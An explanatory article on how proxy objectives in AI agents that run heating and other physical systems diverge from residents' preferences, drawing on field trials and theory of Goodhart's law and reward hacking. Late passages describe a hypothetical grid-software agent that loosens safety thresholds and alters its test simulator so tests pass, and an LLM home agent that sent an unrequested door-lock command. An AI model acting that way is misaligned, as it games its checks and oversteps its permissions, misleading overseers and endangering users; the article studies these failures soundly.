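# Proxy objectives and user preferences in AI agents that control physical systems

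## Agents that control physical systems and the goals they are given

An AI agent that controls a physical system repeatedly takes measurements from it, chooses an action and carries that action out, without a person approving each step. Such agents run heating systems, vehicles, insulin pumps and robots. The agent needs a goal it can compute. What people want from a warm house is hard to compute, so the agent gets a measurable substitute, such as low energy use within a permitted range of temperatures. This substitute is its *proxy objective*. It stands in for *user preferences*, which are how the people affected would rank the possible outcomes, even on matters nobody thought to write down.

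For example, an agent might control the heating in a house on a January evening. A *sensor* in the hall reads 20 °C. At seven o'clock the agent lowers the *setpoint*, the temperature that the heating system holds, to 18.5 °C. The heat pump, which is the *actuator* (the part that acts on the world), slows down. By nine the electricity meter shows a saving, but a resident is cold and turns the dial back to 20 °C.

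The agent chose 18.5 °C from its readings using a rule called its *policy*. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It receives a number called the *reward* at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. If the reward here is simply the negative of the electricity used, the agent did well by that measure until the resident got up and walked to the hall. The record shows a rise in consumption at that point but not the reason for it.

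Such corrections, or *overrides*, are common. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) found that in single-occupant homes the average occupant changes the thermostat by hand 0.9 times a day, with a spike in the evening. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments that put smart thermostats into randomly chosen households. Based on almost four million logged events, it concludes that users' behaviour reduced the savings. Engineering models had predicted larger savings because they assumed a perfectly compliant occupant.

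### Three kinds of controller

The oldest kind is the feedback controller, which compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, set out the versions in use. A plain thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls a fixed margin below the setpoint, switches it off when the room reaches the setpoint, and in between leaves it as it was. The margin spares the equipment constant switching, at the price of a temperature swing of at least 1.1 °C. A proportional controller makes the heat output grow with the error, and settles with a leftover error of

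$$\frac{\Delta}{1 + K K_p}$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the disturbance in degrees, $K$ is how strongly the room responds to heating and $K_p$ is how strongly the controller responds to error. With $K K_p = 8$, a drop of 3 degrees outdoors leaves the room a third of a degree too cool for as long as the cold lasts. A further term that accumulates past error removes that too. None of this arithmetic touches the question of whether 20 °C is the right temperature. The target comes from outside the loop, and when the resident turns the dial to 21, the goal is 21.

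An optimiser chooses the setpoint itself. In model predictive control (MPC) the controller reads the current temperature and the weather forecast, uses a model of the house to predict what each possible sequence of actions would do over the coming hours, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It applies the first action only, then repeats the whole calculation at the next step. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, give the usual form of the problem:

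$$\min \sum_i \text{energy cost}_i + \rho \sum_i s_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T^l_i - s_i \le y_i \le T^u_i + s_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the predicted temperature, $T^l_i$ and $T^u_i$ are the edges of the *comfort band*, and the slack $s_i$ is how far the prediction may fall outside it. The slack is included because a wrong forecast or an undersized heat pump can make it impossible to stay within the band. But it also makes comfort a *soft constraint*, a requirement that the controller may violate in exchange for a penalty set by the weight $\rho$.

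RL puts the same trade into the reward. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses

$$r_t = -\omega \lambda_E P_t - (1-\omega)\lambda_T \sum_i c(T_{i,t})$$

where $P_t$ is the power drawn, $\omega$ sets the balance, the two $\lambda$s are scaling constants, and $c$ is zero between 20 and 26 °C and otherwise counts the degrees outside. On this reward 20 °C and 23 °C are equally comfortable. In winter 20 °C is cheaper, so training pushes the policy towards the bottom edge of the band, and a resident who likes 22 has no term in the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), which also weighs comfort against energy in a single sum, adds that nobody knows in advance how a real building will respond to an action. An RL agent has to learn that from data, or from a simulator.

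Some learning agents leave the setpoint to the user. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list designs in which RL only tunes the constants of an existing feedback loop, so the resident's 20 °C remains the goal. The resident no longer sets the goal when the agent chooses the setpoint itself.

The newest agents receive their goals in words. Home energy managers generally require preferences as schedules, setpoints or numerical weights, and *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026) observes that residents don't naturally describe what they want that way. He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings*, built a prototype around a large language model. One module collects meter readings and the state of each appliance. The model takes these as input, along with text profiles of the household, the building and the tariff.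 It then classifies the request and calls functions to query and then control devices. In a test of 120 requests with simulated devices, the agent's accuracy was 86% for device control, 74% for scheduling and 49% for estimating costs.

An instruction in words leaves more for the agent to interpret than a dial setting does. Given the instruction "If there's no one at home, save energy", one configuration of an agent in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) switched off the appliances but also sent the door lock a command that nobody had asked for. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for smart-home assistants, tells the agent to ask a clarifying question whenever a request has several reasonable interpretations. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had agents turn plain requests into appliance schedules. Over seven days,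 the agents achieved at least 96.7% of the extra savings that an optimal schedule could have made over an off-peak timer. But when the researchers gave them conflicting constraints, low cost did not guarantee safe or feasible behaviour.

### When the setpoint stops being the goal

The clearest view of the change comes from a 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana, with people living in it. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran the heat pump there for about a month under MPC and, two winters later, for about a month under RL. The occupants' schedule was 18 °C from midnight to six and 20 °C otherwise. In the baseline the thermostat simply followed it. Under MPC and RL the schedule became $x^{\text{target}}$ in this cost, which covers the next 24 hours:

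$$w_d \max(u) + \Delta t \sum \left[ w_e u + w_c \left| x - x^{\text{target}} \right| \right]$$

The first term is the cost of peak power $u$, at \$0.80 per kilowatt, and the second is the cost of energy, at \$0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The third is a penalty for each degree of difference between the indoor temperature $x$ and the schedule, for each hour the difference lasts. Every hour, the agent sent the thermostat a setpoint it had chosen.

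On a cold day, the reinforcement learning (RL) controller generally kept the house one to two degrees cooler than the occupants had asked for, and used 79.4 kWh. Model predictive control (MPC) stayed closer to the schedule and used 85 kWh, and the baseline used 92.9 kWh. Over the whole trial, after correction for the weather, RL saved 20.9% of heating energy relative to the baseline and MPC saved 18.1%. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for RL runs from 2.6% to 38.3%). When Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation without counting savings from a cooler house, the savings fell to 8.0% for RL and 11.3% for MPC, so by this estimate more than half of RL's savings came from heating the house less than the occupants had asked for.

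Turning up the dial changes a feedback controller's goal. With an optimiser, it changes only one number in one of the objective's three terms, and only if the designer has connected the dial to that term. Otherwise, the next hourly command may replace the user's setting.

*Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) notes that in MPC the objective dictates the trade-off between comfort and energy, and compares a comfort-driven version with one that minimises power. It therefore matters who writes the objective. The *designer* builds the controller and decides what form its objective can take. The *deployer*, who may be a manufacturer, a landlord or a utility, sets the objective for a particular building. The *user* lives at the resulting temperature. In Indiana the researchers were designer and deployer, and the occupants supplied the schedule. The literature uses these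 terms inconsistently. Shi and Jones, for example, define the user as whoever sets the limits the controller works to. This may be a resident at home or the staff who run a large building. In the second case, the people who work at desks there are not users by this definition, even though the temperature affects them.

### Four causes of an unwanted result

A cold resident on a January evening is consistent with at least four different faults, and they call for different repairs.

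The objective may be wrong. It has no term for comfort, or its comfort band reaches down to 18 °C. A better model of the house then makes matters worse, because the agent finds the bottom of the band more reliably. (There is a theory of why a goal that covers only part of what people want can do more harm than no optimisation at all.)

An agent can also have a suitable objective and pursue it badly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from a problem with the objective itself, using the example of a trading system that loses money. If the system was trying to make money but misjudged a share price, it failed through a lack of competence rather than because of its objective. He reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from the objective, and admits that the distinction is not always easy to draw.

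The Indiana house trial shows how hard it can be to tell a poor objective from an acceptable one that the agent pursues badly. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the cool rooms on that cold day to the comfort price in the objective, which for RL was \$3 per degree-hour. Their own figures make this doubtful. At that price, staying one degree below target for 24 hours incurs a \$72 penalty, while all the electricity RL used that day cost about \$12 at \$0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Under the reward as written, keeping the rooms warm would have been worth several times what it cost. A more likely cause is the simpler internal cost function that the agent used for planning. The agent first fitted this function to the old controller's behaviour, then adjusted it every night toward the reward. The weight on temperature started near zero and was still rising when the trial ended, while the weight on the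 expensive backup heater stayed high. The agent's model of the house had also drifted so far that it predicted sunshine would cool the rooms. The objective therefore seems to have been tolerable but badly pursued, and a longer run or better data might have fixed the problem.

Neither repair helps if the deployer wanted the heating kept low. A landlord who pays for the heating and caps it at 18 °C gets what he asked for, and so does a utility that cuts heating at the evening peak and, in some programmes, locks the thermostat while it does so. An engineer would find no bug in either system. Carlsmith's definition doesn't cover either case, since the behaviour is intended, though he does remark that designers' intentions "might not be good".

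Finally, users may disagree. *Genie* (2016), a study of thermostats in office buildings, found one zone with an abnormal number of setpoint changes. Two people with conflicting temperature needs shared an office there and changed the setting several times a day. No single temperature satisfies both, and an agent would also have trouble learning from the log of their changes. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation environment for building control, notes that an override can generally be read as a sign of discomfort, but in that office each override that relieved one person's discomfort made the other uncomfortable.

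The record doesn't always show which fault occurred. The occupants in Indiana could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the agent had let the house get cold. The other two came in mid-February, when the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, as scheduled. The schedule may have been a poor record of what its author wanted on those days. Alternatively, the person who complained may not have written the schedule, or may have been sitting somewhere colder than where the sensor was.

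### What is particular to physical systems

A house responds slowly to changes in heating. The values that Mulayim and colleagues fitted for their MPC model imply that the indoor air takes about four and a half hours to complete 63% of its response. A resident who is cold at nine is feeling the effect of a decision the controller made at seven or earlier, and it has made several more hourly decisions since. Turning up the dial doesn't warm the room at once. Radiators full of hot water also keep heating a room after the boiler stops.

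The agent also has little information. In Indiana, it read the temperature in the return-air duct, but the thermostat that executed its commands used a sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating early. No sensor measured the heat stored in the walls. The agent had even less information about the people, with three survey forms in thirty days compared with a temperature reading every hour.

A software agent can often restore a file, but an agent that controls a physical system cannot undo a cold night or a dose of insulin. Designers therefore hesitate to let an agent learn by trial and error in an occupied building. One survey cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that only 11% of RL studies on building control had reached a real building. Mulayim and colleagues counted just 43 days of earlier residential field tests. They addressed the risk with a *hard constraint*, a limit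 that applies however much breaking it would save. Neither controller could send a setpoint below 17 °C.

Everyone in a room shares one temperature, including guests, children and tenants who never saw the settings. The prototype by He and Jazizadeh works from a profile of a family of four, two adults and two children. When somebody asks it to lower the air conditioning after ten at night, it can store a standing rule that "the user" prefers a lower setpoint at that hour every day, even though the other three family members sleep in the same house.

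## Why pursuing part of what users want can leave them worse off

An objective for a heating agent might cover energy use and temperature but leave out air quality. In winter a house has to heat the fresh air it takes in, so the agent can save energy by reducing ventilation, which makes the air worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this kind of side effect mathematically and worked out when the harm must outweigh the gain.

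### The model

In the model, $L$ numbers describe the state of the world. Each number $s_i$ measures an attribute that a person cares about, such as warmth. The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. When $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute therefore requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value $b_i$.

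The person can change the world only through a robot, which in the paper means any AI agent. They name $J$ of the attributes, fewer than $L$, and give the robot a proxy utility $\tilde U$ that depends on those alone and rises continuously with each. The robot then changes the world in small steps. If $f$ is its rate of change, the state at time $t$ is

$$s^{(t)} = s^{(0)} + \int_0^t f(u)\,du$$

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumptions about the route are that every state along it is possible and that the proxy approaches the highest value available, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

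They first prove that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. Suppose the robot has finished while fresh air is still above its minimum. It could give up a little of that air, spend the freed resources on warmth, and raise the proxy, so it hadn't finished. This doesn't require the robot to have any aversion to fresh air. Air has no weight in the proxy, so moving resources from air to anything the proxy does count is a gain.

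This might still be a decent outcome, if the floor is a comfortable one. The main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *$u$-costly* if utility ends at or below $u$ as the proxy approaches its maximum. (If the proxy only comes near its maximum now and then, utility has to keep returning to about $u$ or lower.) They prove that these two statements are equivalent:

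1. For every $u$, the set of states that are possible and have utility of at least $u$ is *compact*. Here this means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.
2. For every $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than $L$ attributes, and every unnamed attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. If this holds and at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level $u$, regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

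### Twelve units to share

In this invented example, a house has 12 units of resources to divide between money saved, warmth and fresh air. Utility is the product of the three, so a warm house with no fresh air has zero utility. The proxy is money saved times warmth. The last two columns show how fast utility would rise with a little more warmth or fresh air.

| Money, warmth, air | Proxy | Utility | Worth of more warmth | Worth of more air |
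|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 34.8 | 7 | 1.2 | 34.8 |

At the start, the house has more fresh air than it needs. The agent trades the surplus for savings and warmth, and utility doubles from 32 to 64. The agent then keeps trading away fresh air. By the last row, the proxy has more than doubled again, but utility has dropped to 7, well below its starting value. An engineer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

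Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with a quantity they call *sensitivity*:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

This sensitivity is how much utility the person gains from putting one more unit of resources into attribute $i$. In the example, its values are in the last two columns. At (4, 4, 4) all the sensitivities are equal, so no small exchange between attributes raises utility. After that, each unit of air is worth more than the warmth or money it buys, but the agent keeps selling it. With these numbers, the worth of another unit of air always equals the proxy, because both are money times warmth, so it rises as the agent does better by its own measure.

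Whether the residents end up better or worse off depends on how far fresh air can fall. If the house leaks so much that fresh air can't fall below 2 units, the agent stops at (5, 5, 2) and the residents have a utility of 50, which is more than they started with. They break even if this floor is about 1.07 units. A hard constraint, such as the 17 °C minimum in the Indiana trial, is a floor that a designer adds on purpose, so it protects only the attributes the designer has thought of.

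The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users of a website. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resource than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

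The "human" in the model is the designer, who has a single utility function. The paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. The mathematics stays the same if $U$ is a tenant's utility and the proxy is the landlord's objective, but then the tenant is the one left worse off and cannot rewrite the proxy.

### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy is to make the objective refer to the whole state of the world. The agent holds every unnamed attribute at its starting level and improves only the named ones, using the person's real utility function with the other values fixed. Any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in utility. But the agent has to keep a large and mostly unknown set of attributes constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain hard. The agent can also miss large improvements. In the twelve-unit house, with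 air held at 8, it can't improve on the starting split of the other four units, so utility stays at 32 instead of reaching 64.

The other remedy is for the person to review what has happened at regular intervals, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Reviews alone aren't enough, because between two of them a robot could destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so a person who plans for the worst case should switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into included ones. They also assume that utility is concave and the constraint convex. If the proxy then includes the $J$ attributes with the highest current sensitivities, every rise in the proxy within some region around the current state also raises utility. The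 person has to choose a new set of attributes before the state leaves that region.

When a person has to keep the proxy up to date, they must know what they care about most at the moment and notice when that changes, which is a lot to expect of them. The robot has to move slowly enough to stay inside the safe region between checks, and it mustn't obstruct the person when they change the proxy. A house responds slowly, so the speed requirement is awkward to meet there.

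Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. At each step, the person names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best possible state, but it requires everything that each remedy requires.

### Ways a proxy can fail

So far the proxy has failed because it left something out, but a proxy can also mislead in other ways. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something, an observation now known as *Goodhart's law*. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

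*Regressional* Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for luck. If an agent tries twenty heating schedules, one per night, and keeps the one with the lowest consumption, it may just have picked the schedule it tried on a mild night. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated over the usual range but not beyond it. Closing a few vents makes a house cheaper to heat and less draughty, but closing all of them makes the air stale. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

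In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. A warm hall usually means a warm living room, because the same boiler heats both. But an agent that opens only the hall radiator raises the hall reading and leaves the living room cold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) gives a similar case from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to reward length gets longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure. A tenant under a landlord's temperature cap might put a cold pack next to the sensor to get more heat. Gao and colleagues apply the term to an agent that manipulates its own proxy. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but expected that later ones might.

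While Goodhart's law concerns what happens when a proxy is optimized hard, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, classifies what is wrong with the proxy itself. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right factors in the wrong proportions, as when a heating reward counts both energy and discomfort but gives discomfort too little weight. An *ontological* error is measuring a different thing to capture the same concept, such as using air temperature to judge the comfort of a resident sitting beside a cold window. An error of *scope* is measuring the right thing over too small an area. In the paper's example, a city monitors traffic speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Similarly, a heating agent that counts comfort only in the living room can shift discomfort to a back bedroom. These errors need different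 fixes, since changing a weight won't help if no sensor covers the bedroom.

Some proxies go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied such rewards in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) points out that everybody knows the difference in chess, where a player protects the queen in order to win. The difference is less clear in a house. Suppose a family wants a damp wall dried and puts up with a noisy dehumidifier until it is. If the agent's reward also gives credit for running the dehumidifier, the agent may earn the most reward by never finishing the job.

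Marklund and colleagues' example has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, the means with reward −1, and the end with a large reward $M$. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, which it can leave only with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It can stay in the means indefinitely. Suppose that $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and that the proxy gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Staying in the means then yields a proxy reward of 1 per step. Going on to the end whenever possible yields only about 0.21 per step, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the ordinary state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the means forever, for a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, this happens whenever the proxy's reward for the means is above about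 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

In general, Marklund and colleagues consider proxies $\hat r$ that, up to scale and a constant, satisfy

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of a state, meaning what the person can expect to gain from that state onward. The paper proves that in the three-state example, if $\beta$ stays above any fixed positive amount, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the worst outcome. The proof covers only that example, but the paper predicts similar trouble wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in.

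Designers often add such credit on purpose because it speeds up learning. It can also get in unnoticed when an agent learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. The usual learning method assumes that people judge only what happens in the episodes they are comparing, so it treats the vegetables as enjoyable. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder to get the key, but the agent stayed on the top rung. Learned rewards can also lose information by merging different things. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this "objective compression" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

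### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy by means that lower what it was meant to stand for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that rule it out. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

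where $J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect. In other words, a switch from one policy to the other is an improvement by one reward function and a loss by the other. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One published example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely treat them as equal.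 If the kitchen is worth 3, it can't, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the other two rooms together.

These cases are safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also act at random, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom fails, because it can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the user, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1.

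Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can choose from all *stochastic* policies, which may pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result holds whenever the available policies include an *open set*, meaning some policy together with all small variations of it. It also holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. It uses the fact that total reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions differ by more than scale, there is always a direction in which one rises and the other falls.

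Safe proxies exist when an agent chooses from a finite set of policies. A heating agent that can only choose between a few tested schedules could have a proxy that is simpler than the residents' real preferences but never ranks two schedules in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by noting that the guarantee can fail if the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. It also examines agents with the right objective but a faulty model of the world, such as the Indiana agent whose model predicted that sunshine would cool the rooms. Like a faulty proxy, a faulty model can reverse the ranking of two policies, and even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid this.

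Skalse and colleagues' result does not require diminishing returns or rising costs, so it covers more situations than the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. But its conclusion is much weaker, because a proxy counts as hackable if a single harmful exchange exists anywhere, even if no optimiser would make it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and note that only five of the nine settings in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* led to reward hacking.

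Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition starts from a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable way of acting, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the starting division of the twelve-unit house, then with a floor of 2 units of air the agent ends at a utility of 50, above the reference's 32, so the proxy passes this comparison. It is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because utility reached 64 before falling to 50.

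### When a partial objective does no harm

Many partial objectives can still work. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell depends on every attribute drawing on the same limited resources. An agent that heats the water tank at night, when electricity is cheaper, saves money without making anyone worse off if the water is just as hot in the morning. The theorem also requires that trading one attribute for another becomes less favorable as the trade continues. If utility in the twelve-unit house were the sum of the three attributes, every division would be worth 12, and ignoring the air would not reduce utility. Even where the rest of the argument applies, a high enough floor is sufficient protection, as the break-even calculation showed.

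Whether pursuing a proxy harms users also depends on how wrong the proxy can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large errors are. Suppose a comfort estimate is usually off by half a degree. Whether it is also occasionally off by ten matters a great deal, because a search for the highest score tends to find those occasions.

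Finally, an agent can do good by stopping early. In the twelve-unit house, a weak optimiser that got stuck at (4, 4, 4) would serve the residents better than a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more generally that, with objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, catastrophe comes from the agent's competence. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximised some arbitrary reward would rearrange its surroundings to suit that reward, and people would probably find the result terrible.

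Their theorem sets a minimum on how much a designer has to convey to make such an objective safe. For a fully informed optimiser to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big)$$

bits of information about the true preferences. Here $q$ is roughly the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. The remaining term, $p$, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the outcome where it is highest. With a threshold of 0.5, $q$ at 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. The reason for dividing by $p$ is that one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

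The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. A designer who knew that people hate a house at 5 °C could then infer nothing about how they feel about one at 6 °C. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, but they still assume that the clusters are independent of each other. Real preferences are more regular, so the bound is better evidence that the problem can become severe than of how much information a real designer would need.

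A hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid illustrates the danger. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger depends on the agent being competent, because an incompetent agent's code would have been rejected.

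By contrast, a heating agent that can only send setpoints between 17 and 23 °C can easily reach each of its few possible outcomes, so the minimum is tiny, and the worst outcome is a cold house or a large bill. The harm a partial objective can do therefore depends on what the agent controls as well as on how well it optimises. Giving the same agent control of the ventilation, the door locks and its own sensor settings would make the omissions in its objective more dangerous, even if the objective stayed the same.

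Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting blindly, as long as the agent is kept close to its uninformed behaviour. Developers do this by penalising departures from a base policy or by ending training early. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of restraint exist. To find the right amount, developers have to measure what users actually get, because the proxy keeps rising after the best stopping point.

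## How the weight on comfort decides what an energy-saving controller does

An objective can include comfort and still leave residents cold, because somebody has to put a price on comfort and may set it too low. In most building controllers a single number sets that price. The controller minimises

$$\sum_t \left(\kappa_t + w\,v_t\right)$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the cost of energy in step $t$, $v_t$ is how far the temperature is outside the comfort band, and $w$ is the weight. Suppose the cost is in cents and the violation in *degree-hours*, where one degree-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour. Then $w$ is an exchange rate between the bill and the resident. At a weight of 10, the controller spends up to 10 cents to spare the residents an hour at one degree below the band. If sparing them would cost 11 cents, it leaves them cold.

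Some studies state the exchange rate between comfort and energy. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017), the weight makes a 1% improvement in comfort worth 300 watts. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, price energy, discomfort and overworked equipment in euros and add them up. In one simulated zone, their controller cut this total by 70.4% compared with a constant setpoint. The total includes a price for discomfort that no resident actually pays, so the 70.4% is not the saving on the heating bill.

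More often the weight is a fraction without units. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) mostly keeps its simulator's default of 0.5, which it describes as a complete balance between comfort and power. But the formula also multiplies watts and degrees by scaling constants. With the same weight of 0.5, a degree counts as much as 1,000 watts if the constant for power is one thousandth, and as much as 10,000 watts if it is one ten-thousandth. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) uses a similar reward with a weight of 0.1 and both constants set to 1.

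Researchers seem to choose these weights mostly by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites Togashi's review of 79 studies, which found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. Researchers who use this method stop adjusting the weights when they themselves find the results acceptable.

### The shadow price

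Whether a given weight on comfort is too low depends on how much energy it takes to provide comfort. The *shadow price* of a requirement is how much worse the agent does on its other goals when it meets the requirement a little more strictly.

A hypothetical house loses an extra 150 watts for every degree it is kept warmer. Its heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, so each degree takes 50 watts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the shadow price is 1 cent per degree-hour. With a comfort weight of 2 cents per degree-hour, the controller holds the house at the bottom of the comfort band. With a weight of half a cent, it saves 1 cent for every degree-hour below the band and incurs a penalty of only half a cent. Each further degree brings the same saving and the same penalty, so the controller turns the heating off rather than keeping the house slightly cool.

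The shadow price also changes with the weather. On a very cold night the heat pump might deliver only 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, which doubles the price to 2 cents. If the extra heat has to come from an electric backup heater, the price is 3 cents. A weight of 2.5 cents then keeps the residents warm all winter except when they most need heating, on the nights that require the backup heater.

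More generally, let $K(v)$ be the lowest energy cost at which the controller can run the house with a total violation of $v$. The controller looks for the lowest value of $K(v) + wv$. As long as each further degree-hour of cold saves no more than the one before, it keeps to the band whenever

$$w > -K'(0)$$

The right-hand side is the shadow price, the saving from the first small violation. When the weight is above the shadow price, a soft constraint has the same solution as a hard one, so raising the weight further changes nothing. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty *exact*.

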